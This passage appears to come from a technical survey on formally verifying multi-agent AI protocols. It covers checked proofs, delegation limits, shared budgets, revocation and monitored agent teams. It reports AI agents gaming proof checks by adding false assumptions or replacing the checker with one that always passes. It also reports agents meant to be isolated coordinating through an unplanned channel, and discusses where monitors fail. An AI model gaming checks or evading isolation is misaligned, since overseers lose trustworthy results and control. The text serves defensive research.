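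IC3PO solved all 29 protocols in Goel and Sakallah's comparison within an hour each, while the best of three rival tools solved 23. All 29 were already known to be safe, so the comparison provides little evidence about finding faults. The method assumes that objects are interchangeable, and Goel and Sakallah left ordered values and integer arithmetic to later work. An agent protocol with a budget would need one or the other.

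Later tools handled harder protocols. *Towards an Automatic Proof of Lamport's Paxos* (2021) used Paxos's hierarchical structure to help IC3PO verify the protocol in its original form. The resulting proof contained an equivalent of every invariant that Lamport and colleagues wrote by hand. Cao (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, combined a similar search with LLMs and found invariants for 29 protocols on finite instances. TLAPS then confirmed that these invariants were inductive for every size. One of the 29 was a Raft-based protocol for changing a group's membership, for which no rival tool, including IC3PO, reported a solution.

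### Proofs by AI agents

In TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues gave AI agents a TLA+ model and a property to prove, called a target, but no supporting invariants. An agent must return either a proof that TLAPS accepts or a run that violates the property.

The collection has 265 targets from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues retire targets that have become too easy, and tested models on an active set of 70 targets from 12 specifications. The agents also proved targets outside that set, including 33 from seven specifications that had no earlier proof. One of the seven describes a queue in TLC's own code.

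They ran four OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model had three attempts at every target, and a target counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. The costs below cover all three attempts, including failures, and the last column shows the total cost divided by the number of targets proved.

| Model and effort | Targets proved, of 70 | Total cost | Cost per proved target |
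|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 31 (44.3%) | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 (35.7%) | $98 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 24 (34.3%) | $373 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | 7 (10.0%) | $31 | $4 |

Sol and Astra proved partly different targets. Together, all the models proved 35, exactly half.

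Sol and Astra both proved all 15 targets for FLASH, a cache coherence protocol. These are almost half of the targets Sol proved, and some are fairly easy. One states that a message eventually arrives. The proof shows that delivery stays possible while the message is waiting, and the specification assumes that any step that stays possible eventually happens. Without FLASH, Sol proved 16 of 55 targets, or 29%.

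Other proofs needed insight into the protocol. In the specification of etcd, a widely used data store that runs Raft, Astra proved that no term has two leaders. Its invariant is that no voter has ballots for two candidates in the same term. A ballot is a vote with its voter, term and candidate, whether it is still in a message or already in a candidate's count. Two leaders in one term would each need a majority, the majorities would share a voter, and that voter would have ballots for both. Linking each ballot to what the voter has saved to disk keeps the argument valid after a crash.

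Sol also proved that etcd's logs match in the way Raft requires, but neither model proved that committed logs agree or that committed entries survive. A group of AI agents that relied on such a log would have a proof that two coordinators never serve in the same term, but no proof that coordinators keep the decisions already made.

No model proved the target for Wildfire, another cache coherence protocol. A proof has to match every read to the write that supplied its value and put concurrent operations in an order that the Alpha processor's memory rules allow. Sol proved only the case in which no processor makes a request.

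### Why most attempts failed

Cheng and colleagues classified the failed attempts across all 12 combinations of model and effort, including four that proved nothing. In 1,455 attempts, the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent hadn't found a strong enough invariant or hadn't connected its lemmas to the target. In another 537, the agent handed the entire target to an automatic prover without breaking it up. Syntax errors, time-outs, forbidden edits and wrong counterexamples accounted for only 76.

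Writing more did not make up for lacking a good invariant. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines trying to prove two leadership properties of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, and proved neither. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements in transit as claims of support for a leader, which let one argument cover most of the protocol's steps.

Agents use TLC and Apalache, a model checker based on an SMT solver, to reject bad invariants before trying to prove them. They run the test for counterexamples to induction described earlier, with numbers limited to a small range. For the lock described above, an instance with two agents is enough to reject the first candidate. The violating step also shows that the invariant must rule out two agents being past the lock together. The agent writing the proof adds this condition and checks again.

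A pass is weaker evidence here than in the method of Pnueli and colleagues, because a general TLA+ model may not satisfy the conditions of their theorem. The agents are instructed to treat a pass as evidence only. Its strength also depends on how they run the check. Astra tested an invariant for a database protocol by using TLC to simulate runs from the initial states. TLC found no violation, but the simulation only sampled reachable states and didn't test whether the invariant was inductive. Astra then gave the whole preservation argument to a solver, which failed to prove it.

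### Why a model can write the proof

Some agents tried to get a pass without a valid proof. They added a false assumption, cited a lemma that nobody had proved, or replaced the proof checker with a program that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues use three safeguards against this:

- **Fixed statements:** agents can't change the model or the target, or add assumptions.
- **Tracked dependencies:** a proof counts only if every lemma it relies on also has a valid proof.
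- **Clean grading:** a fresh copy of the tools checks the proof, outside the environment the agent could alter.

Under the first rule, an agent could not have introduced the unproved axiom behind Khan's theorems.

With these safeguards, it doesn't matter whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, or how many wrong proofs came first, because the checker examines every step. Users still have to trust the checker. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant used in mathematics and software verification, relies on a small trusted kernel to check proofs. Veil, a 2025 framework for verifying protocol models, is built on Lean. TLAPS users have to trust more software, including the solver Z3, and Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly. An agent that makes thousands of attempts may be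 more likely than a person to trigger such a bug.

A checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what its designers meant. One target for etcd was meant to require that later leaders keep every committed entry. It compared a leader's term with the term in which a server created the entry, instead of the term in which the group committed it. An agent disproved the target with a run of 47 steps, which exposed the mistake. If the target had been true but too weak, the agent could have proved it and nobody would have been warned.

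The model can be wrong as well. Astra found a 58-step run with four writers in which SlateDB, a database, lost data while recovering its log. An old writer was delayed so long that it wrote a marker into a slot where the garbage collector had just deleted data, and another writer then skipped that slot. Cheng and colleagues say engineers had heavily model checked this group of log protocols. The engineers may have missed the fault because their models had too few writers or because the run was too long. Astra proved all four targets after a repair to the model.

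In another log protocol, TLC had failed to detect data loss because it always tried overlapping branches of the specification in the same order. Adding more agents would not have changed that order.

### What cheaper proofs change

Sol proved all 15 FLASH targets for about $25 at high effort. Another cache coherence proof, the one that prompted the development of TLC, took two person-years. The protocols differ, and the $25 doesn't include writing or correcting the FLASH specification, but the gap is large enough to change what an engineer should try.

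If a passed check leaves a 17% chance of a fault, as in the earlier example, a proof attempt that costs a few dollars is worthwhile even if it fails more than half the time. The engineer should still run TLC first, since it is the quickest way to find an ordinary fault and the agent will need a working model anyway. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a property is false or just hard to prove, so for the 35 targets in the benchmark that no model proved, the evidence is still limited to whatever finite checks have covered.

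Most of the remaining human work is in the specification. Someone has to decide what counts as one step, which failures can happen and which properties matter. They then have to read the theorem closely enough to notice if it is too weak, which takes just as long when the proof is easier to produce.

The results may apply best to protocols that resemble cache coherence, such as Token Coherence and S-Bus. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because none of the 12 specifications in the active set describes agents that pass authority to one another.

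## Delegation chains, shared limits and revocation

When agents can delegate, an engineer has to choose several parameters besides the number of agents. These include the depth of a chain (the number of hops from the person who started it), its branching (how many sub-agents each agent may have), and the number of roots (independent sources of authority, such as two departments that share a worker agent). Another is the amount of work in flight, which consists of messages, scheduled jobs and reservations that can still take effect after the agent that created them has stopped.

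Limiting the depth of a delegation tree doesn't limit how many sub-agents each agent has or how many agents there are in total. If every agent delegates to ten more, a tree three hops deep has 1,110 agents below its root. A model with four agents can contain a chain of three hops or one agent with three sub-agents, but not an agent with two sub-agents that each delegate to two more, which takes seven agents.

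Whether a small-instance check or a short proof extends to any number of agents depends mostly on how much of the system one has to examine to judge a single step.

| Property | What a step has to respect | Parameters that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | the delegator's scope | none |
| Shared budget | past spending and every active agent's allowance | branching, number of roots |
| Forbidden combinations of permissions | the permissions of all active agents | branching |
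| Revocation | where each permission came from, and what is in transit | depth, roots, providers, messages |

### Attenuation at any depth

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a delegation chain as a sequence of signed tokens. Each token contains a hash of the previous token and lists the actions its holder may take, called its scope. A trusted service, which is ordinary software and not an LLM, signs a new token only if the token's scope is a subset of the delegator's.

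Write σ₀ for the scope that the user grants and σₙ for the scope after n further hops. The claim is that σₙ ⊆ σ₀ for every n:

1. With no further hops, the scope is σ₀, which is a subset of itself.
2. Suppose σₙ ⊆ σ₀. The service signs the next token only if σₙ₊₁ ⊆ σₙ, so σₙ₊₁ ⊆ σ₀ as well.

This is the same reasoning used for inductive invariants, but the induction is on the length of a chain instead of the length of a run. It still holds when delegation branches, because every token has one parent and therefore one chain back to the user.

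Patil states that the property holds by construction. It depends on the service being implemented correctly and is not derived independently of that design. TLC found no violation of this property or five others, and its largest search covered 2,744,789 states. The search adds little for attenuation, since the two-step argument already covers every depth.

The argument works because "is a subset of" is transitive, but "is compatible with the intent of" is not. A request to report on benefit claims could lead to a subtask to collect the claimants' records, and then to one that copies those records to an outside server for analysis. Each subtask may look compatible with the one before, although the last is far from what the user wanted. Patil's service avoids this gradual drift by comparing every subtask with the original request, but it relies on a fallible classifier. In a stress test, the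 intent check accepted 20 of 23 carefully paraphrased attacks.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as permission to read a mailbox only from inside the company network. When the agent makes a request, an authorization engine evaluates the chain and its conditions using a graph of relations between users, agents and resources. Scopes must narrow along each chain. They prove preservation and the soundness of agent authorization. The kind of engine they build on also requires an acyclic graph. The induction above requires something similar, because if A's authority came only from B and B's only from A, there would be no first grant to start from.

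An engineer can also limit the delegation depth. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the first block of a token sets the scope, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum depth. Each delegating agent appends a signed block, and verification fails if a block widens the scope. An example identity document in the paper sets the maximum depth to three. With that limit, a model checker could cover every permitted chain length, which helps with properties that have no simple proof by induction. Token size and verification time don't require such a low limit, since each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes and verification at depth five still takes less than a millisecond.

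Attenuation doesn't require a depth limit, and setting one doesn't bound the number of branches. AIP lets an agent narrow its own token without contacting the issuer, which is convenient, but someone who examines only one chain can't tell what agents on other branches have spent.

### Two successors with one budget

Some agents modify their own code and run the new version as a successor. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and occupy one production slot. It creates two successors, both with harmless changes. If a rule checks each successor separately against the original limits, both pass and each inherits the agent's full authority, so together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

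Attenuation holds at every step because each successor's limit of 100 is no higher than its parent's. The fault is the same as in design A, except that here the agents create the extra spenders. If every agent creates two successors with full limits and then retires without spending, three rounds produce eight agents that can spend 800 in total.

A model with three agents exposes this fault if the original agent can have two successors and the engineer lists the group limit as a property to check. If each agent can have only one successor, the model passes at every depth.

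Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose an agent may send customer records to an internal archive and press releases to outside addresses. If the system stores the permitted resources and destinations in separate lists, one successor may keep access to customer records and another access to outside addresses. When the two work together, or somebody merges their code, they can send customer records to outside addresses, which nobody authorized.

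Zhu and Wang therefore treat a permission as a complete combination of operation, resource, destination, purpose and so on. Each action must fit a permission that one agent currently holds, so two agents can't combine parts of their permissions into a new one. This works only if the description of an action includes every detail that matters. If the first agent passes customer records to the second, and the gatekeeper doesn't track where the text came from, the second agent's message may look like an ordinary press release.

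### Conserving a budget across a population

In the protocol, a ledger outside the agents' control records each agent's allowance and spending. Each protected action, such as a payment, passes through a broker that consults the ledger. An agent can create successors only through a transaction that deactivates it and activates them at the same moment. The successors' allowances cannot total more than what their predecessor had left.

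For example, suppose the first agent has a budget of 100 and two production slots, so that two successors can both make payments.

| Event | Spent so far | Unspent allowances of active agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 0 starts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| agent 0 spends 25 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| agent 0 splits into agents 1 and 2 | 25 | 40 + 30 | 95 |
| agent 1 spends 10 | 35 | 30 + 30 | 95 |
| agent 3, running agent 0's old code, replaces agent 2 | 35 | 30 + 30 | 95 |
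| an operator revokes agent 1 | 35 | 30 | 65 |

The invariant is that past spending plus all unspent allowances never exceeds the original grant of 100. It holds at the start. A payment moves money from unspent allowances to past spending. Replacing or splitting an agent passes on at most what it had left, and shutting an agent down removes its allowance but not its past spending. No step increases the total, so the agents together can never spend more than 100, however long or branched the delegation chains are.

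The proof is short because each step changes the entries of only one agent and its successors, even though the invariant refers to every agent. The transaction has to be atomic. If the ledger activated a successor in one step and deactivated its predecessor in a later one, a crash in between could leave both able to spend the same money.

The fifth row of the table covers rollback. An agent that returns to an earlier version of its code receives a new identity and an allowance no larger than that of the agent it replaces. Otherwise a population could recover its spent budget by reinstalling old software.

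This safety comes with restrictions. When the operator revokes agent 1, its 30 unspent units don't pass to agent 3. New authority can come only from an independent grant, which the ledger accepts only when the population has no active agents. The protocol also has no operation for merging two agents and their allowances. Because every split retires the predecessor, a model of an orchestrator that keeps working after it delegates would have to split it into a new version of itself and a sub-agent.

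Each independent grant starts a new root with its own budget, so total spending can grow with the number of roots. A separate ceiling limits the unspent money that active agents hold at any one time, but a population can still spend 100 under one root and another 100 under the next without exceeding the budgets or the ceiling. Whoever issues the grants has to limit the total across roots.

### Why revocation depends on history

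A list of current permissions may not be enough to determine which agents should keep a permission after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, an organisation grants a permission to agent 1, which grants it to agent 2. In the second, the organisation has also granted it to agent 2 directly. In both cases the same agents hold the permission, and the same agents can reach one another through chains of grants. But if the organisation revokes its grant to agent 1, agent 2 loses the permission in the first case and keeps it in the second.

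The same construction works with N agents in a chain. Each of the N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts may be present or absent without changing who can reach whom, but a later revocation can reveal whether any particular shortcut exists. This gives at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories, or about 3.5·10¹³ for ten agents, that have the same current reachability but require different decisions later.

Choi and colleagues also calculate exactly how many states a correct monitor must distinguish. The counts below are for one permission and assume that a revocation removes only the grant it names. They leave out one state that the formal model uses after an invalid request.

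| Agents | Without revocation | With revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 33,554,432 |
| 6 | 64 | about 6.9·10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.3·10³⁰ |

The number of bits a monitor must store therefore grows with N² instead of N. With six agents, an unrestricted grant graph is already very large for a model checker. Recording only how many agents hold the permission would make the model smaller but would discard the information needed for revocation.

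The memory grows more slowly, roughly as N log N, if each agent can receive a given permission from only one other agent and losing a permission also cancels the grants that depended on it. But no agent can then have a backup source of authority.

LLMs don't reliably work out these dependencies on their own. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models short extracts from the event history and tested them on 16 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. A pair counted as solved only if both answers were right. Each model solved at most two pairs from the extracts alone, but 15 or 16 when it was also given the decision by a trusted source.

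The population ledger handles revocation by storing each agent's full line of ancestors. Revoking an ancestor adds it to a permanent list, and the broker rejects any new action from an agent with an ancestor on that list. Each successor's record contains all its predecessor's ancestors, so induction again covers every depth. The operator doesn't have to find the descendants, because the broker rejects each one's next request, even if it was offline during the revocation.

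When agents don't check for revocation before every action, the number of actions they can take after a revocation grows with the number of agents. Patil's service checks every call to a high-risk tool, but for medium-risk tools an agent checks for revocations only at regular intervals. If the interval is ten seconds and each agent takes two actions a second, one agent could take 20 more actions after a revocation, and a thousand agents could take 20,000.

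### Work already in flight

The ledger can reject later requests because all protected actions pass through it. Agents that use several providers have no such single point. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controller then successfully cancels the task and revokes its token, and the local process exits. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action.

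Asking every provider whether it has work left doesn't solve the problem, because a task may be in transit between providers. Suppose provider P sends a task to provider Q and then reports that it has no work left. Q has not received the task yet, so it reports the same. Both reports are true, but the task then arrives at Q and runs. Zhu and Wang use this example to prove that local reports are not enough without an account of the messages between providers.

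Stopping everything descended from the task can also be wrong, because a shared worker may have authority from two roots, A and B. If either root is sufficient, the worker may continue under B after A withdraws, but if it needs both, it has to stop. The protocol records each minimal set of roots that is sufficient for a piece of work, and which set the work is currently using. With ten roots, there can be up to 252 such sets. Switching to another set is an atomic step that can't change the remaining operation or widen its effects, so relabelling work from A as work from B isn't enough.

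### Accounting for every message

The protocol revokes one root at a time, in five steps:

1. **Cut:** the root's ledger retires the current authority and freezes two lists, one of the providers and channels involved and one of every message already sent between providers under that authority. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority from the retired grant.
2. **Fence:** each provider installs a barrier at the point where it decides whether an action may go ahead. The barrier rejects all later requests under the retired authority.
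3. **Local accounting:** each provider reports what happened to every remaining piece of work. It must have ended, lost any way of causing a further action, or moved to another sufficient set of roots. Actions accepted before the fence need individual receipts.
4. **Message accounting:** every message on the frozen list must have exactly one final outcome. Its destination accepted it as a named piece of work, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
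5. **Verdict:** a verifier combines the reports and issues a certificate only if nothing is missing or inconsistent.

In the example with P and Q, the message is on the frozen list but has no outcome, so the verifier withholds the certificate. If Q accepts the message, the resulting task must appear in Q's own report. If Q has already installed its fence, it rejects the message.

Matching each message to its outcome is safer than comparing totals. Suppose P sends two messages, and a retry causes Q to acknowledge the first one twice while the second is still on its way. The totals match, but the second message has no outcome.

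The cut and the fences can't happen at the same instant, because notice of the cut reaches providers at different times. An action that reaches a provider after the cut but before that provider's fence may still go ahead. Revocation under this protocol doesn't undo such actions, but the certificate must account for each of them.

The proof covers any finite number of tasks and messages. It uses induction on the order in which tasks were created to show that every task that depends on the retired authority appears in some provider's report. Each such task either existed at the cut or came from another task or message already included. No new message under that authority can enter the frozen list, and the fences prevent any new action once the certificate exists.

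The verifier can also return "not quiescent" when it finds live work, or "indeterminate" when evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns either result into a certificate by itself. If a provider offers no way to list or block its remaining work, an outside observer can't distinguish a provider with no work left from one with a delayed callback. Zhu and Wang prove that, in this case, no method can certify every finished shutdown without ever certifying an unfinished one.

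### Evidence for the two protocols

Zhu and Wang support both protocols with written proofs and a finite set of tests. They don't report checking the proofs with a tool such as TLAPS.

| Evidence | Population ledger | Revocation protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions behind the safety proof | 10 | 9, plus 2 for eventual completion |
| Test cases with the expected outcome | 64 of 64 replays | 17 of 17 |
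| Altered records that a separate checker rejected | 28 of 28 | 44 of 44 |
| Crashes and orderings | 16 crash points, 32 command orders | one restart, one process with outdated data |

The assumptions of both proofs include complete mediation, unforgeable records, atomic transactions, and complete information about where authority came from. Under these assumptions, the proofs hold for any number of agents and any depth of descent.

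The 64 replays are 32 cases that Zhu and Wang ran through two interfaces to the same ledger. Repeating the cases through the second interface tests whether it translates commands correctly, but doesn't independently test the ledger's rules. Most of the 32 cases don't concern group limits. A simple rule that checks each successor separately gets 29 of them right, missing only the copied budget and two faults involving ancestry. Only a few of the cases behind the full score therefore provide evidence about the population as a whole.

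The ledger program is also narrower than the model in the proof, because it allows only one active agent to hold each kind of permission. It couldn't run the example in the table above, where two agents make payments. Zhu and Wang also connected the ledger to software from two public projects on self-modifying agents. In each case, the ledger activated one real descendant and rejected its predecessor. For one of the projects, they supplied the code change themselves instead of letting the agent evolve.

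A late action succeeded, as expected, in three of the 17 revocation cases, two with cancellation alone and one with a cut but no fence. The provider's barrier rejected the same action in two cases with both a cut and a fence, so the fence is the part that stops late work. Only six of the 17 cases ended in a certificate, and the tests used simulated endpoints on one machine.

The tests add evidence that a program can carry out the steps in the proofs, recover from selected crashes and reject particular kinds of tampering. Unlike TLC, they don't search all reachable states. For example, they cover 32 command orders, generated from five yes-or-no choices about two competing successors, and run the commands one at a time. Neither the tests nor the proofs establish that providers such as banks and cloud services will supply the required fences and receipts.

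An exhaustive check of small instances would complement this evidence, partly because it could expose a mistake in the written proofs, as Zave intended her Chord model to do. The examples above suggest that these instances need at least two successors per agent, two levels of descent, two roots, two providers and two messages in transit.

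## Whether running agents stay inside the checked model

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs a protocol for a fixed team of three to seven LLM agents, checks that team with TLC and then runs it. Because TLC checks the same team that is deployed, the result does not need to be extrapolated to larger teams, but someone still has to show that the running agents behave like those in the model.

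### From a task description to a monitored team

In TraceFix an LLM designs the protocol (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) and TLC looks for faults in it:

1. The LLM reads a description of the task and lists the agents, locks, shared counters and message channels. Each channel has a sender, a receiver and a fixed set of message labels, such as "submit" or "revise". This list is the topology.
2. The LLM writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary program code that a translator turns into TLA+.
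3. TLC checks that no two agents ever hold the same lock and that the team never deadlocks. It also checks that once all agents have finished, no lock is still held and no message is unread.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the LLM receives the counterexample and rewrites the steps, leaving the topology as it is.
5. Once TLC finds no violation, software copies each agent's steps into its prompt. A monitor configured from the topology rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

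The model contains no LLM and instead represents each judgement an agent has to make as an either/or branch, for example "either approve the draft or ask for a revision". TLC explores both options in combination with every order of the other agents' steps, so it checks a choice that the LLM makes once in a thousand runs as thoroughly as the usual one. However, it covers only the options that somebody wrote into the model, so the check doesn't cover a reviewer that tries to split the draft in two if no branch allows it.

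TraceFix also handles queue limits differently from the bounds described earlier. Its channels have no built-in capacity, and "no channel holds more than three messages" is one of the invariants. If a run puts a fourth message in a channel, TLC reports a violation, whereas a constraint would make TLC skip the rest of that run without reporting it. A pass therefore shows that no channel in the model ever holds more than three messages, so the limit has not excluded any behavior from the check.

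Xia and colleagues repeated five of the searches with message limits of 3, 5 and 7. Four passed at all three limits, but passing at 3 already guarantees passing at 5 and 7. The fifth, a manufacturing task, ran out of time at every limit, although it is listed among the tasks verified within a minute. Xia and colleagues say that some hard tasks needed a lower limit or simpler retries to fit. If the limit is only an invariant, lowering it can't shorten a search that passes, so for the listed result they must either have simplified the manufacturing model or let the limit cut off part of the search.

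### How the verified teams performed

The benchmark has 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty each. The scenarios include shared software development, drug discovery and chip fabrication. TLC passed 30 of the 48 protocols (62.5%) at the first attempt, but only four of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs.

One of the repaired protocols has seven agents writing a survey paper. In the first version, a data analyst handled one request from each of four researchers and then stopped. If the reviewer sent a section back, its author asked for new figures and waited for an analyst that had already stopped. The reviewer then waited for the author, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample was 97 steps long. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps working until every researcher has reported that it is done.

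Xia and colleagues then ran the teams in simulated workplaces. They ran each of the 48 tasks three times under every combination of four ways of running the agents, two LLMs and three levels of injected faults, for 3,456 runs in total. The results below are for the stronger LLM, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row.

| Runtime | What controls coordination | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
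|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | verified steps in prompts, plus the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts only | the same prompts and tools, without topology checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | a program that manages all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | a shared chat room, with no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Xia and colleagues claim on their project page that the monitored runtime matches or beats the others on all metrics, but the mediator had about half as many deadlocks and livelocks as the monitored runtime. The trade-off was that the mediator left a lot of work unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

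This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the first three runtimes all use the verified protocol. To measure that effect, Xia and colleagues ran two versions of the protocol for each of 15 tasks, one that had failed TLC and one that had passed, both under the monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed version and 14.1% with the passing one (about 42 and 19 of 135 runs). The 15 tasks presumably come from the 18 that needed repair, which would explain why even the verified rate is above 8.8%.

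Repairs don't change the topology, so the monitor should permit the same operations before and after a repair. The improvement probably came from better instructions in the prompts, which an LLM can still fail to follow.

### Why verified teams still got stuck

A safety result for the model also holds for the running team if every run of the team is also a run of the model. TraceFix's monitor doesn't guarantee this, because it checks that each operation is on the permitted list but not that the operations come in the verified order.

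Suppose two agents each need a repository lock and a build-server lock, and in the verified steps they always take the repository lock first. Each agent performs four operations: taking and releasing each lock. The monitor accepts all six orders that release each lock only after taking it, but the model contains only one of them. If one agent takes the build-server lock first while the other takes the repository lock, each will wait forever for the lock that the other holds.

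Mutual exclusion doesn't have this weakness, because the locks enforce it whatever the agents do. The monitored runs had no lock violations with either LLM, while the chat-only runs with gpt-5-mini had 879.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents that departed from the verified order. That is plausible for the deadlocks, but the figure also includes livelocks, in which agents keep acting without making progress. TLC did not check for livelocks, so a team could follow the verified order and still livelock. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a reviewer may legitimately reject drafts any number of times, and requiring termination would rule out such a protocol.

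The deadlock test can miss agents that are stuck, because TLC reports a deadlock only when no agent can take a step. If two agents block each other while a third keeps revising its draft, TLC reports no deadlock. The checks for leftover locks and messages also miss this case, since they apply only once every agent has finished.

In some cases the model was also simpler than the system. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that timed out. The remedies included simplifying the model's retry behavior while leaving the simulation's unchanged. The running agents could then obey their prompts and still do things that TLC had never checked.

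Xia and colleagues propose a monitor that also tracks each agent's position in its verified steps. This would prevent the lock problem above, although the mediator's results suggest that strict control can leave more tasks unfinished. The monitor also can't make an agent act. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, explains that a gate can refuse a call but can't enforce a duty, such as running a diagnostic after every repair. Likewise, a gate can't make an agent release a lock if the agent has stopped responding.

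### Assumptions that a general proof keeps

A proof for every N removes the limit on the number of agents, but it still applies only to the model. Like a small-instance check, it assumes mediation, that agents influence one another only through the modelled channels, and that each agent keeps to its modelled role. For example, a worker that starts assigning work to others has become an orchestrator, which the model may not contain.

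In July 2026, OpenAI ran security evaluations in which the agents were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel the design did not provide, and used it to coordinate large joint projects.

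In a model of the intended design, these agents would share nothing, so any invariant about a single agent that held for one would also hold for 1,200. The proof would take a line or two and would be valid for the model, but it wouldn't cover the system OpenAI was running. Checking the model with more agents wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the model left out a channel between them.

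An engineer who doubts that agents are isolated can add to a small model a channel that lets any agent send anything to any other, then check which properties still hold. The cap in design C still holds, because messages can only affect which payments the agents attempt, and the model already allows any attempt at any moment. It fails, however, if a message contains a credential for reaching the bank directly. Deadlock freedom in TraceFix is more fragile, because a message could persuade an agent to abandon its verified steps.

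The unplanned influence can also come from an agent's own conversation. Khan's server had no record of an agent reusing text from it, and a proof for any number of agents would not cover such reuse either.

### Keeping the deployment as small as the check

If engineers have checked only seven agents, the simplest way to make the result apply is to refuse to start an eighth. The component that starts agents has to check the count and start the agent in one atomic step, as with a payment in design C. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could bring the total to eight. The component should also free a departing agent's place only when that agent has no locks or messages left, unless the model covers new agents that inherit them.

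Extra work then has to wait, and checking soon becomes slow as the limit rises. In one TraceFix scenario with one lock per agent, the search grew from 525 states with three agents to about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, roughly eightfold for each added agent. The seven-agent search took 57 seconds. At the same growth and speed, ten agents would take about eight hours and twelve about three weeks. Designing and checking a new protocol within the tested range takes much less time, averaging about ten minutes and $4.33 per task.

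A cap on the number of agents also permits smaller teams, for instance after one crashes. A check of exactly seven agents doesn't cover six, so the engineer has to check every team size and role combination the deployment allows, or stop the whole team when one agent fails.

The runtime can enforce limits on queues and delegation depth in the same way. If TLC has proved that no channel ever holds more than three messages, a limit of three doesn't affect agents that follow the protocol, and a fourth message is a sign that the system is no longer behaving as modelled. If the protocol sometimes needs room for a fourth message, the limit changes its behaviour. For example, two agents will deadlock if each is waiting to send to the other's full queue, which wouldn't happen with unlimited queues. The engineer then has to model what happens when a queue is full and repeat the check. A limit on delegation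 depth sends work back up the chain when an agent would otherwise have delegated it, so agents near the top may become a bottleneck.

Larger workloads can run as many separate small teams. If two teams share no variables, neither can change anything the other reads. Every reachable state of the pair therefore combines one reachable state from each team, so an invariant of one team holds however many others are running. The engineer should still check each kind of team separately, because in a joint model of 200 teams, TLC would report a deadlock only if all 200 were stuck.

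Teams that are kept separate can't draw on a common pool. To keep 200 teams within a budget of 10,000, an organisation can give each team 50 and never move money between them. A team that needs 60 then has to stop, even if the other 199 have spent nothing. Some resources can't be divided. Xia and colleagues mention that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give each agent its own copy of the files, but a laboratory can't copy an instrument that several agents need. Copied files also have to be merged eventually, and that shared step needs its own check.

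Someone also has to show that the teams are separate. They can start by listing everything that one team can change and another can observe, including accounts, long-term memory, logs and shared limits on calls to an LLM provider. The permissions for these should not overlap. Testers can then look for routes that the list omits. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. Such tests take staff time and computing power, and have to be repeated when the infrastructure changes. A failed attempt to break the isolation is useful evidence but doesn't prove that no route exists.

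### Wording the result in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power but new to AI developers. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI had introduced them into its model development process.

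Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Formal methods are one of their seven families of evidence. A TLC result fits this structure, but "we formally verified the coordination protocol" is a poor claim, because it doesn't tell a reader which agents or faults the check covered. For the team writing the survey paper, a better entry would be:

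| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | No two agents hold the same lock. Until all agents finish, at least one can take a step. When all have finished, no lock is held and no message is unread. |
| Instance | Seven named agents, six locks and 17 channels, in a stated version of the model. TLC completed the search, with 7.7 million states. |
| Bounds | No channel holds more than three messages. TLC tested this as an invariant. |
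| Assumptions | Agents reach shared resources only through the monitored tools, have no other way to communicate, and follow their steps in the verified order. |
| Extrapolation | None. The runtime starts these seven agents and refuses any others. |

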